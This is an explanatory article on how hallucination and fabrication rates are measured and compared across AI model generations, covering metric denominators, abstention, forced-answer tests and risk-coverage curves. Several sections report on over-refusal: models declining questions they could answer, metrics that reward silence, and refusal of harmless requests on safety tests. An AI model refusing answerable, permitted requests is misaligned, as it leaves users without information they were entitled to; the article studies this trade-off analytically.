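# Measuring whether factual reliability improves from one AI model generation to the next

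## What a fabrication rate counts and what a fair comparison asks

A language model fabricates when it presents a false statement as fact. Most researchers call this hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements that language models generate. When the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation and then for his birthday, it gave three different titles and three dates, all wrong. In work on short questions, "fabrication" sometimes means, more narrowly, an answer that a model gives without the knowledge to support it and that tends to change when someone asks again. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* mentions this usage.

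When developers release a model, they often publish its fabrication rate next to that of the model it replaces. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*, for example, reports that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 on a set of real ChatGPT queries. A lower rate may mean that the newer model knows more or makes less up, but testers' choices also affect both the numerator and the denominator of the rate.

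### Three outcomes of a factual question

The simplest case is a question with a single right answer. The model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain, which means stating that it is unsure or refusing, without giving an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the same three outcomes in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* and call the scheme "deliberately simple". The scheme has no natural place for a hedged reply such as "I would guess 1950".

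Testers therefore have to decide where one grade ends and the next begins. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) prints the instructions for its grader, the model that marks the answers. One sample question asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy. The sample reply admits ignorance, then suggests that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but the instructions class the reply as no attempt. Another tester could reasonably class it as a guess. Jackson and colleagues also use a fourth grade, "partially correct", for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 where the reference answer is 24.8.

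A grader will misclassify some replies even after the categories are defined. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline questions they should decline. It uses a judge model to identify abstentions, and the judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a hand-labeled sample.

### Four rates from the same three counts

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *w* the number of wrong ones and *a* the number of abstentions, so that the test has *N* = *c* + *w* + *a* questions. The model attempts *c* + *w* of them. Its attempt rate, or coverage, is (*c* + *w*) / *N*, and its accuracy is *c* / *N*. Four measures of error build on these counts:

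- Overall error rate = *w* / *N*
- Error rate among attempts = *w* / (*c* + *w*)
- AA hallucination rate = *w* / (*w* + *a*)
- Net score = (*c* − *w*) / *N*

OpenAI's "rate of hallucination" for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, is the overall error rate. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports an AA hallucination rate from AA-Omniscience, its test of 6,000 questions in 42 topics. The denominator of that rate also includes any partially correct answers. The test's headline figure is a net score, multiplied by 100 so that it runs from −100 to 100. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that do not exist, and its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that get any answer at all.

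In a hypothetical test, two models are asked the same 100 questions. The older one answers 30 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 50. The newer one answers 60 correctly and 30 wrongly, and declines 10.

| Measure | Older model | Newer model | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 20/100 = 20% | 30/100 = 30% | Older |
| Error rate among attempts | 20/50 = 40% | 30/90 = 33% | Newer |
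| AA hallucination rate | 20/70 = 29% | 30/40 = 75% | Older |
| Net score | (30 − 20)/100 = 0.10 | (60 − 30)/100 = 0.30 | Newer |

The second and fourth rows can be used to claim progress and the first and third to dispute it, although all the figures are calculated correctly. The overall error rate is the number of false answers per 100 questions. The error rate among attempts is the relevant measure for someone deciding whether to trust an answer the model has already given. The AA hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer.

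The AA hallucination rate can rise even when a model learns more facts and makes no new false statements. Suppose the older model learns 25 of the facts that it used to decline to state, and nothing else about it changes. It now has 55 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 25 abstentions. Its rate climbs from 29% (20/70) to 44% (20/45) because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and there are now fewer of those questions.

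The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering adds *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 on average, so guessing improves the expected score whenever *p* is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues point out that this threshold does not suit every use, because a made-up load limit for an elevator does more harm than a made-up expansion of an acronym. A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which Jackson and colleagues calculate would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. All of those models attempted at least 42% of the questions.

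Real models also do better on some of these measures than on others. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for both accuracy and the headline index, but 15th by hallucination rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. The two models' net scores were within error bars of each other.

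### An 88% rate and a 54% accuracy

Confusion about the denominator has produced some strange published numbers. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) ranked Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and reported a hallucination rate of 88%. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's accuracy as 54%, so the two figures add up to 142%.

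They can do so because the 88% covers only the 46% of questions that the model did not answer correctly. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions (0.88 × 46 ≈ 40.5), and the remaining 6% or so were abstentions and partial answers. Subtracting wrong answers from correct ones gives a headline index of about 54 − 40.5 = 13.5, close to the published 13. Other reports put the accuracy at 53% or 56%, which changes the overall error rate only to 41% or 39%.

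The DeepLearning.AI article nevertheless defines the hallucination rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". By that definition, the model would have answered 88 of 100 questions incorrectly and 54 of the same 100 correctly, which is impossible. An earlier article from the same outlet, *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*, used the correct denominator. The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race* credits the model with 88% accuracy in knowledge tests, apparently mislabeling the hallucination rate as accuracy.

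The overall error rate equals the AA hallucination rate times one minus accuracy, so it can fall from one generation to the next even when the hallucination rate does not. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* notes that the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same 88% hallucination rate as Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro behind two models with 39% accuracy, so its own accuracy was at most 39% and its overall error rate at least 0.88 × 61% ≈ 54%. Gemini 3 Pro's overall error rate was about 40%. It answered more questions correctly, but when it did not have the correct answer, it was as likely as its predecessor to give a wrong one rather than decline to answer.

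### Claims, whole answers and where the facts come from

Most answers outside a quiz contain several claims, so testers have to choose what to count. A claim-level rate is the share of claims that are false. A response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. If an answer makes ten claims and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, about 40% of such answers will contain an error. OpenAI's claim-level rates are far lower than its response-level rates, and it attributes the gap to answers containing many claims.

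The choice changes both the rate and the size of an improvement. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of four models with web access, gives both levels. OpenAI's *GPT-5* names gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3.

| Older → newer model | Claims that are wrong | Answers with a major wrong claim | Correct claims per answer |
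|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → gpt-5-main | 12.9% → 9.6% | 20.6% → 11.6% | 6.8 → 5.9 |
| o3 → gpt-5-thinking | 12.7% → 4.5% | 22.0% → 4.8% | 7.7 → 7.2 |

From GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, the share of claims that were wrong fell by 26%, and the share of answers with a major error fell by 44%. Part of the difference arises because the second figure leaves out answers with only minor errors, so neither column can be calculated from the other. The last column shows that both newer models made fewer correct claims per answer than the models they replaced, about 13% fewer for gpt-5-main.

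Where a model gets its facts also matters. It can answer from memory (which testers call closed-book or parametric), search the web first, or work from a document the user supplies. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* describes the document test as checking whether a model can summarize or answer questions about a text without making things up. A model can do well on this test while knowing little about the subject, because the document supplies the facts. With search, much of the result depends on what the model looks for and finds.

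The three measures can improve at different speeds. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro the error rate fell by 55% on its search test and by 35% on its memory test. The AA hallucination rate did not change between the same two models. A claim that "the new model hallucinates a third less" therefore means little without the test and the denominator.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

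A fair comparison of two generations gives both models the same prompts, incentive to answer and conditions, and uses the same grader. It measures whether the newer model produces fewer false statements and whether it still produces as many true ones.

The second half is needed because a model can pass the first by declining to answer. A model that declines every question has an overall error rate of zero but is useless. A model that learned to decline exactly the questions it would have gotten wrong would pass both halves. It should pass, because its users would get fewer false answers and lose no correct answers, which makes it more reliable even though it has gained no knowledge.

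Two models have the same incentive to answer if they get the same information about the penalty for an error, even if one answers more often than the other. AA-Omniscience, for instance, tells every model that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. If one model then abstains more than another, the difference comes from the models, whereas if only one had received the instruction, the instruction alone could explain the difference. The test conditions include access to search and the amount of reasoning the tester allows. For its GPT-5.2 figures, OpenAI turned search on and set reasoning effort to the maximum available.

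A measured rate can move in at least seven ways while the true answer to the two-part question stays the same:

- A model that declines more questions gives fewer wrong answers, and usually fewer right ones too.
- If the newer model receives a larger share of easy prompts, its average error rate falls even when its error rate on each kind of prompt is the same as before.
- Prompts that testers picked because an earlier model failed on them make that model look worse than it is on ordinary prompts.
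- A new version of a test can be harder or easier than the old one, as when most models scored lower on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* after the company removed questions that had become too easy.
- Shorter answers contain fewer claims, and so give a model fewer chances to make at least one mistake.
- A different grader, or the same grader with new instructions, can move replies between "wrong", "partially correct" and "abstained" although the replies themselves are identical.
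- Any finite set of questions gives a somewhat different rate from another set of the same kind, so a small gap between two models may be chance.

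## How declining to answer changes the measured rate

A model can only be wrong on a question that it answers, so its overall error rate is the product of two other rates:

Overall error rate = attempt rate × error rate among attempts

The overall error rate, *w*/*N*, equals the share of questions the model answers, (*c* + *w*)/*N*, multiplied by the share of those answers that are wrong, *w*/(*c* + *w*). A newer model can lower the overall rate by answering fewer questions or by getting a smaller share of its answers wrong. The overall rate alone does not show which happened.

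### Splitting a change into two parts

Let *A*₁ and *q*₁ be the older model's attempt rate and error rate among attempts, and *A*₂ and *q*₂ the newer model's. The change in the overall error rate then splits exactly:

*A*₂*q*₂ − *A*₁*q*₁ = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) × (*q*₁ + *q*₂)/2 + (*q*₂ − *q*₁) × (*A*₁ + *A*₂)/2

The part with *A*₂ − *A*₁ is the effect of answering more or fewer questions, at the two models' average error rate among attempts. The part with *q*₂ − *q*₁ is the effect of making more or fewer errors per attempt, at their average attempt rate. (To check the formula, multiply out the right-hand side. The mixed terms *A*₂*q*₁ and *A*₁*q*₂ cancel.)

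Kalai and colleagues tested two small OpenAI reasoning models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini, on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They did not tell either model how they would score the answers.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Attempt rate | 97.4% | 36.8% |
| Error rate among attempts | 78.9% | 56.5% |

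The overall error rate fell by 56 percentage points. The attempt rate fell by 60.6 points, which, multiplied by the average error rate among attempts (67.7%), accounts for 41 points of the overall drop. The error rate among attempts fell by 22.3 points, which, multiplied by the average attempt rate (67.1%), accounts for the other 15.

The formula uses averages because the size of each part otherwise depends on which change comes first. The drop in attempts accounts for 48 points of the improvement at o4-mini's error rate among attempts, and 34 points at GPT-5-mini's. Either way, answering less explains more than half of the improvement. OpenAI published an earlier run of the same pair in September 2025, with similar results. In that run, GPT-5-mini abstained on 52% of questions, and the overall error rate fell from 75% to 26%. About 33 of those 49 points come from answering less and 16 from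 fewer errors among attempts.

A different experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows how far abstention can move the rate when the model does not change. They had each of four larger models answer every SimpleQA question twice, then asked the same model whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the first answer stood, and if not, the reply became "I don't know". For GPT-5, the share of wrong answers (accuracy minus the net score) fell from 44% to 14%, while accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. For the other three models (Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5), wrong answers fell by 10 to 32 percentage points and accuracy by 3 to 13. A developer could have shipped GPT-5 with this filter as a new model and advertised a two-thirds cut in hallucinations, even though the model had learned no new facts.

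### What happens when both models have to answer

Kalai and colleagues also ran a forced-answer test to find out how many questions the two small models could answer correctly. They told both models to give their best guess and said that abstaining would earn no credit.

| Forced answers | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.2% | 21.8% |
| Wrong | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| No answer | 0.4% | 1.5% |

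The gap in the overall error rate shrinks from 56 points to 2.6. The accuracy ranking also reverses, with GPT-5-mini now ahead by 1.6 points, or about 70 of the 4,326 questions. That lead is probably not due to chance. Kalai and colleagues compared the models question by question with a permutation test, which estimated that a difference this large would turn up less than 1% of the time if the two models were equally good. So the newer model's factual knowledge seems slightly better, but the improvement is much smaller than the fall in error rate from 76.8% to 20.8% suggests.

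The forced answers also change how to interpret the 15 points attributed in the split to fewer errors among attempts. A model can lower its error rate among attempts just by skipping the questions that are hardest for it, so those points don't necessarily reflect better knowledge.

GPT-5-mini seems to have declined the questions it was more likely to get wrong. When it had to answer, it attempted another 61.7% of the questions. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its results on the questions it had already been willing to answer stayed about the same, it got about 91% of the extra ones wrong, compared with 56.5% of those it had chosen to attempt. If it had skipped the same number of questions at random, its error rate among attempts would have been about 78%, almost the same as o4-mini's 79%.

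By this estimate, better answers account for only about one of the 15 points. The other 14 come from which questions the model skipped, and the 41 points come from how many it skipped. The estimate is rough, because the instruction to guess may also change how a model works on a question, and some forced guesses are right by luck. But SimpleQA answers are names, dates and numbers rather than choices from a list, so luck cannot add much.

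Choosing the right questions to skip is a useful ability in itself. It is hard to tell from these runs whether o4-mini also has this ability, because it hardly ever declined. Testing for it would require telling the model that wrong answers lose points, as open rubrics with error penalties do.

### What users gain from a model that declines

For every 100 SimpleQA questions, someone who switches from o4-mini to GPT-5-mini gets 56 fewer wrong answers and about 5 fewer right ones, or about 12 wrong answers avoided for each right answer lost. The switch is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a twelfth as much harm as a right answer does good, which is likely in most factual research.

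The ratio is specific to this test, on which both models get more than three quarters of the questions wrong when they have to answer. On easier questions, a model that declines as readily would lose more right answers for each error it avoids.

OpenAI's published guidance for its models similarly ranks a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. By that standard, GPT-5-mini is the more reliable of the two models, and a company could truthfully announce far fewer false answers.

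However, the newer model's lower error rate does not mean that it can answer many more questions correctly. This matters when a developer builds the model into a product that always needs an answer, such as a tool that fills in every field of a form. There, the model can't avoid errors by declining to answer, and the forced-answer figures suggest that its error rate would be close to the older model's.

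### When answering more looks like getting worse

Conversely, a model that starts to answer questions it used to decline will usually make more false statements, even if its factual knowledge has improved.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, has audited chatbots since July 2024 by asking them about false claims in the news. Its *AI False Claims Monitor* grades each response by whether the chatbot debunks the claim, gives a non-response (such as saying it lacks the context to judge) or repeats the claim, with or without a caveat. Each audit tests every chatbot on a sample of ten false claims, using three styles of prompt for each claim.

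In NewsGuard's *August 2024 -- AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2024), the ten chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time. A year later, NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) put the figure at 35%. Over the same year, non-responses fell from 31% to zero, so the share of responses debunking false claims also rose, from 51% to 65%.

NewsGuard (2025) put "average fail rate doubles" in the subheading of its press release. In the body, it also reported that a broader fail rate, which counts non-responses as failures, fell from 49% to 35%.

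In the two-part split, about 9.5 of the 17 extra points come from answering more questions and 7.5 from a higher error rate among attempts, which rose from 26% to 35%. Some of that rise may again reflect which questions the chatbots used to skip. NewsGuard notes that they had often cited data cutoffs or declined to weigh in on sensitive topics, and the prompts they skipped for those reasons are probably harder than average.

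Falling abstention does not explain the whole increase, however. According to The Decoder, Perplexity debunked every false claim in August 2024 and repeated 46.67% of them a year later. It had no non-responses in 2024, so its whole increase must come from worse answers, harder claims or both. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that the chatbots had also gained web access, and that NewsGuard blames much of the increase on unreliable pages they found there.

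The measured change also depends on which months are compared. NewsGuard published the same three shares for September 2024, November 2024 and July 2025, when it tested 11 chatbots instead of ten.

| Audit | Repeated | No response | Debunked | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| September 2024 | 18% | 20% | 62% | 23% |
| November 2024 | 27% | 18% | 56% | 32% |
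| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

If the anniversary report had come out one month earlier, it would have shown an increase from 18% to 20%, with a lower error rate among attempted answers than the year before. The chatbots are unlikely to have become much worse between July and August 2025. The false claims differ from month to month, and NewsGuard suggested that July's results looked good because there was less fast-moving news. Ten claims are also a small sample, and their subject makes a large difference. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found in a July 2026 audit of pro-China claims that chatbots gave false information 35% of the time on claims about Taiwan and 20% on claims about the West.

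Later figures do not settle the trend. For January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots, but its public summary has no non-response rate, so the split cannot be calculated. The public summary for May 2026 has no rates at all. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that six chatbots debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. NPR left out the prompts that try to make a chatbot produce misinformation and did not grade declining to answer separately, so its result cannot be added to NewsGuard's series.

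### o1 and o3 on PersonQA

A better-known apparent drop in reliability came in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) published the system card (a report on safety tests) for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 had a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 16% for the older o1. Software developer Simon Willison (2025) found the doubling interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines, and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test.

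The correct and wrong rates that OpenAI published for PersonQA are probably both shares of all questions, with abstentions making up the rest, although OpenAI describes the benchmark as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If both rates were shares of attempts, they would add up to 100%, because every attempt is either right or wrong. They add up to 63% for o1 (47% correct and 16% wrong) and 92% for o3 (59% and 33%). The SimpleQA figures in the same table support this interpretation, since those for o4-mini add up to 99%, which matches the 1% abstention rate that OpenAI later published for that model.

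| PersonQA | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% |
| Wrong | 16% | 33% |
| No answer (remainder) | 37% | 8% |
| Error rate among attempts | 25% | 36% |
| AA hallucination rate | 30% | 80% |
| Net score | 0.31 | 0.26 |

On these figures, o3 attempted 29 more questions per 100 than its predecessor and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. About 9 of the 17 extra wrong answers come from attempting more questions, and 8 from a higher error rate among attempts. OpenAI's explanation is that o3 makes more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate. One would expect this pattern from a model that has at least as much factual knowledge as its predecessor and has begun to guess on harder questions.

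o3 was not necessarily the better model for users. It gave 12 more right answers but also 17 more wrong ones, so users benefit only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 70% of the benefit from a right one. The net score fell slightly. o3 did make more false statements about people, as headlines reported, but the figures are weak evidence that it knew less about them.

### Metrics that reward silence

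A model scored only on accuracy gains nothing by abstaining. In OpenAI's example, a model that does not know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point if it guesses, and earns nothing if it answers "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini, despite giving nearly four times as many wrong answers.

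Some hallucination metrics have the opposite flaw, because a model that declines almost everything can get a very low rate while knowing very little. In June 2026, the model with the lowest AA hallucination rate, at 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, which has about one billion parameters and is tiny by current standards. It still ranked first in September, when the runner-up had 12%, according to Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard.

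The most accurate model on the same leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly and had an index of 43. It therefore answered about 24% of the questions incorrectly, for an AA hallucination rate of about 73% (24/33). That rate is higher than the tiny model's, so comparing the two by hallucination rate alone would favor the less accurate model.

Partial credit for abstaining can have a milder form of the same effect. In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) ask models to describe a person or thing and include three specific facts, each worth one point. An abstention earns one point. A model that always abstained would therefore get a third of the available points, the same as a model that got one fact right and two wrong in every answer.

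Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, asks models to summarize more than 7,700 articles for its leaderboard, and a detection model checks each summary against its article. Vectara calculates the hallucination rate only on the articles that a model summarizes, so a model could improve its ranking by refusing long and complex articles, where hallucinations are more common. For this reason, Vectara also publishes the answer rate, which is the share of articles the model summarized.

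Vectara's chart of the 25 best models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%, which limits how much refusals can distort the measured rate. The leading model hallucinated on 3.3% of the articles it answered. Even if it had refused 5% of articles and would have hallucinated on all of them, its rate over all articles would have been 0.95 × 3.3% + 5%, or about 8.1%. That is still below Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%, so the leader's refusals cannot explain its lead over that model. Refusals could matter for models that are only a point or two apart.

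### The cost of declining answerable questions

An answer rate treats all refusals alike, but declining is the best response when a question rests on a false premise or has no known answer. When the model knows the answer, there is a good case for counting a refusal as a failure, because the user leaves without information the model could have supplied. NewsGuard makes this argument about news, calling a chatbot that keeps avoiding questions "an incomplete product".

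Developers already count needless refusals in safety tests. OpenAI tests whether its models comply with harmless requests that look dangerous, such as translating the sentence "How do I build a bomb?" On this test, o1 scored 86% and o3 scored 84%. Factual tests seldom include a similar measure, partly because the tester has to know what the model would have answered had it not declined.

A forced-answer test can show how many correct answers a model withholds by declining. GPT-5-mini got 21.8% of the SimpleQA questions right when it had to answer. When it could decline, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. It therefore withheld more than a quarter of the correct answers it could give, which the error rate does not show.

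Counting each skipped question as a mistake would still be too harsh. When GPT-5-mini guessed on questions it had preferred to skip, it was right only about one time in eleven. Unless it could tell which guesses were right, answering those questions would have given users about ten wrong answers for every extra right one. NewsGuard's broader fail rate counts a non-response the same as a repeated falsehood, which is why it fell in a year when false claims nearly doubled.

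A tester could check whether the model was right to decline a question by making it answer that question several times. If it is correct nearly every time, it should have answered. If it is correct only occasionally, its answers were probably guesses, and declining was reasonable.

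## Comparing models at the same willingness to answer

When a model declines a question, the tester does not see the answer it would have given. An ordinary test therefore measures each model on the questions it answered, and two models rarely answer the same set. A forced-answer test reveals the missing answers, but most published results come from ordinary tests, so it helps to know how much those results can show on their own.

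### Best and worst cases for the missing answers

Suppose a model had also answered the questions it skipped, and its other answers had stayed the same. Its overall error rate would have been between *w*/*N*, if it got all the skipped questions right, and (*w* + *a*)/*N*, if it got them all wrong. The width of this range is the abstention rate, *a*/*N*.

| SimpleQA, ordinary run | Wrong | No answer | Error rate if it had answered everything |
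|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.8% | 2.6% | 76.8% to 79.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.8% | 63.2% | 20.8% to 84.0% |

The whole of o4-mini's range lies inside GPT-5-mini's, so the ordinary run cannot show which model knows more. (The forced-answer rates, 79.3% and 76.7%, both fall within these ranges.)

The wider range narrows if we assume that a model does no better on the questions it skips than on those it attempts, which is probably true. GPT-5-mini got 56.5% of its attempts wrong, so its error rate on the full test would then be between 56.5% and 84.0%. This still includes o4-mini's entire range.

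*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) treats abstentions as missing data. It defines a classifier's counterfactual score as its expected score "had it not been allowed to abstain". The method estimates from the answered inputs how the score depends on the input, predicts scores for the skipped inputs, and then corrects the result using each input's estimated chance of being answered. In one simulation, two classifiers were right on 86% and 81% of the inputs they answered, but would have been right on 86% and 74% of all inputs if they had answered every one. Comparing only the answers they gave would have shown a gap of 5 percentage points instead of 12.

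The method works only if the classifier has some chance of answering every input. If it always skips a certain kind of input, data on other inputs can't show how accurate it would have been on that kind. Testers can ask a language model the same question many times to get an occasional answer, but it will decline some questions every time. The method also assumes that, for a given question, the decision to abstain is unrelated to whether the answer would have been right. A reasoning model may violate this assumption, because the same chain of reasoning can lead to both a bad answer and the decision to withhold it.

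### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

Another approach is to compare the models when both answer the same share of questions. It comes from research on selective prediction, which *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) traces to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Chow derived the best rule for trading errors against rejected cases in 1970, and El-Yaniv and Wiener formalized the trade-off in 2010 in its modern terms, coverage (the attempt rate) and risk (the error rate among attempts).

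To draw a model's risk-coverage curve, a tester takes these steps:

1. Get an answer to every question, with a confidence score for each answer.
2. Sort the answers from most to least confident.
3. Keep the answers above some cut-off, treat the rest as abstentions, and calculate the error rate among those kept.
4. Move the cut-off from the top of the list to the bottom and plot the error rate against the share of questions answered.

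The confidence score can be the probability the model assigns to its answer, a number it states when asked, or the level of agreement among repeated answers. Only the order of the scores matters, so a model whose scores are all too high can still have a good curve.

In a hypothetical test of ten questions, the older model gets its four most confident answers right and the other six wrong. The newer model gets five right, but they are its first, third, fifth, sixth and eighth most confident answers.

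| Share of questions answered | Older model's error rate | Newer model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 40% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 33% | 33% |
| 80% | 50% | 38% |
| 100% | 60% | 50% |

The curves cross at an attempt rate of 60%. The older model is more reliable below that rate because its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, while the newer model is more reliable above it because it can answer more questions correctly. Which model is better therefore depends on how many questions the user needs answered, unless one curve is lower at every attempt rate. The right-hand end of each curve is the forced-answer error rate, which confidence does not affect because the model must answer every question.

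*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) shows why single scores can't replace comparing models at the same willingness to answer. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, while another answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first is not necessarily better at deciding when to abstain, since the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

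A model that chooses when to abstain gives only one point on a plot of error rate against attempt rate. The tester can draw the other model's curve and read off its error rate at the same attempt rate. For the two SimpleQA models, that means keeping o4-mini's most confident answers until they cover 36.8% of the questions, which is GPT-5-mini's attempt rate. Without o4-mini's confidence scores, the tester can calculate only limits on its error rate at that point. If its confidence ranked every right answer above every wrong one, the rate would be 44%. If its confidence were unrelated to correctness, the rate would be about 79%. GPT-5-mini's error rate of 56.5% is between the two, and o4-mini would match it if the answers kept included 78% of its right answers.

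At a fixed attempt rate, a model can have a lower error rate because it gives better answers or because it is better at choosing which questions to skip. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects for TruthRL, which trains a model with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Using three models and three sets of questions, they compared TruthRL with the starting model plus an outside filter that withheld low-confidence answers. On average, the starting model had gotten 84.3% of the questions that the TruthRL models skipped wrong. The figure was 59.5% for a filter based on the starting model's raw probabilities and 84.6% for one based on semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. So the trained models were no better than a good filter at choosing what to skip, and their remaining advantage came from answering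 better.

The same could be true of a new model generation that appears to have learned when to answer "I don't know". To find out, testers would have to give the old model a good filter too. They should also fit the filter separately for each model. Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often weakened a model's confidence signals, but that refitting the filter largely restored its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

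### Problems with the area under the curve

Researchers often summarize a curve by the area under it, or AURC. With *N* questions and *R*ₖ the error rate among the *k* most confident answers, a common version is the average

AURC = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*_N) / *N*

A lower area is better. In the ten-question example, the older model has an area of 0.26 and the newer one 0.38, so the older model scores better on this measure, even though it makes more errors than the newer one when both must answer 80% or more of the questions.

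This happens because the most confident answers count in nearly every term of the average. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the weight of an error on the *k*-th most confident answer as 1/*k* + 1/(*k*+1) + … + 1/*N*. On a test with SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, an error on the most confident answer counts about 13 times as much as an error in the middle of the ranking. Much of the area therefore reflects very low attempt rates, which few products use.

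The area also depends on both the model's knowledge and the quality of its confidence scores. A model that learns more facts will usually get a smaller area even if its confidence is no more informative than before, so Gu and Hopkins proposed additional measures in 2023 that separate the two.

Areas under the curve from different papers may not be comparable. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for example, starts its curve at a coverage of 1/*n* instead of zero and rescales the area to match. It also warns that pooling results from several test rounds can give a noticeably different area than averaging the rounds.

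Reporting the error rate at a few stated attempt rates is clearer, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does for 80% and 90%. But these error rates still depend on the confidence score used as well as the model. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), a small Qwen model attempting 80% of the questions on one science test had an error rate of 36.9% with a likelihood-based score and 27.1% when it checked its own answers instead. On a second test, a different likelihood-based score did better than self-checking. A tester who used one score for the old model and another for the new one could produce an apparent improvement of about ten points just by changing the score.

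### Separating discernment from caution

Signal-detection theory describes the decision to answer with two numbers. Sensitivity measures how well a model distinguishes the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. The criterion is the amount of evidence it needs before it answers. Two models can have the same sensitivity even if one is more willing to answer than the other.

Let *H* be the share of questions the model answers among those it would get right, and *F* the share it answers among those it would get wrong. With *z* the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

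*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A *d*′ of zero means the model is equally likely to skip questions it would get right and questions it would get wrong, and a positive criterion means it is cautious about answering. The formulas assume that the evidence for the two kinds of question follows normal distributions with equal spread. They don't measure how much the model knows, which requires a separate figure such as forced-answer accuracy. Item response models can also account for skipping by giving each test-taker a separate trait for it.

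The two SimpleQA runs give rough estimates of *d*′ and the criterion for GPT-5-mini. It answered 16.0% of questions correctly when free to decline and 21.8% when forced to answer, so *H* is about 73%. It answered 20.8% incorrectly when free to decline and 76.7% when forced, so *F* is about 27%. Its *d*′ is therefore about 1.2 and its criterion about zero. Given one question it could get right and one it could not, its evidence would be stronger for the first about 81% of the time. The same calculation is impossible for o4-mini, which hardly ever declined.

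In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this analysis to successive model generations, but used agent tasks rather than factual questions. Their test has 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair and should refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs by a small change such as a missing tool or conflicting records. They reversed the sign of the criterion, so a higher value means the agent is more ready to act.

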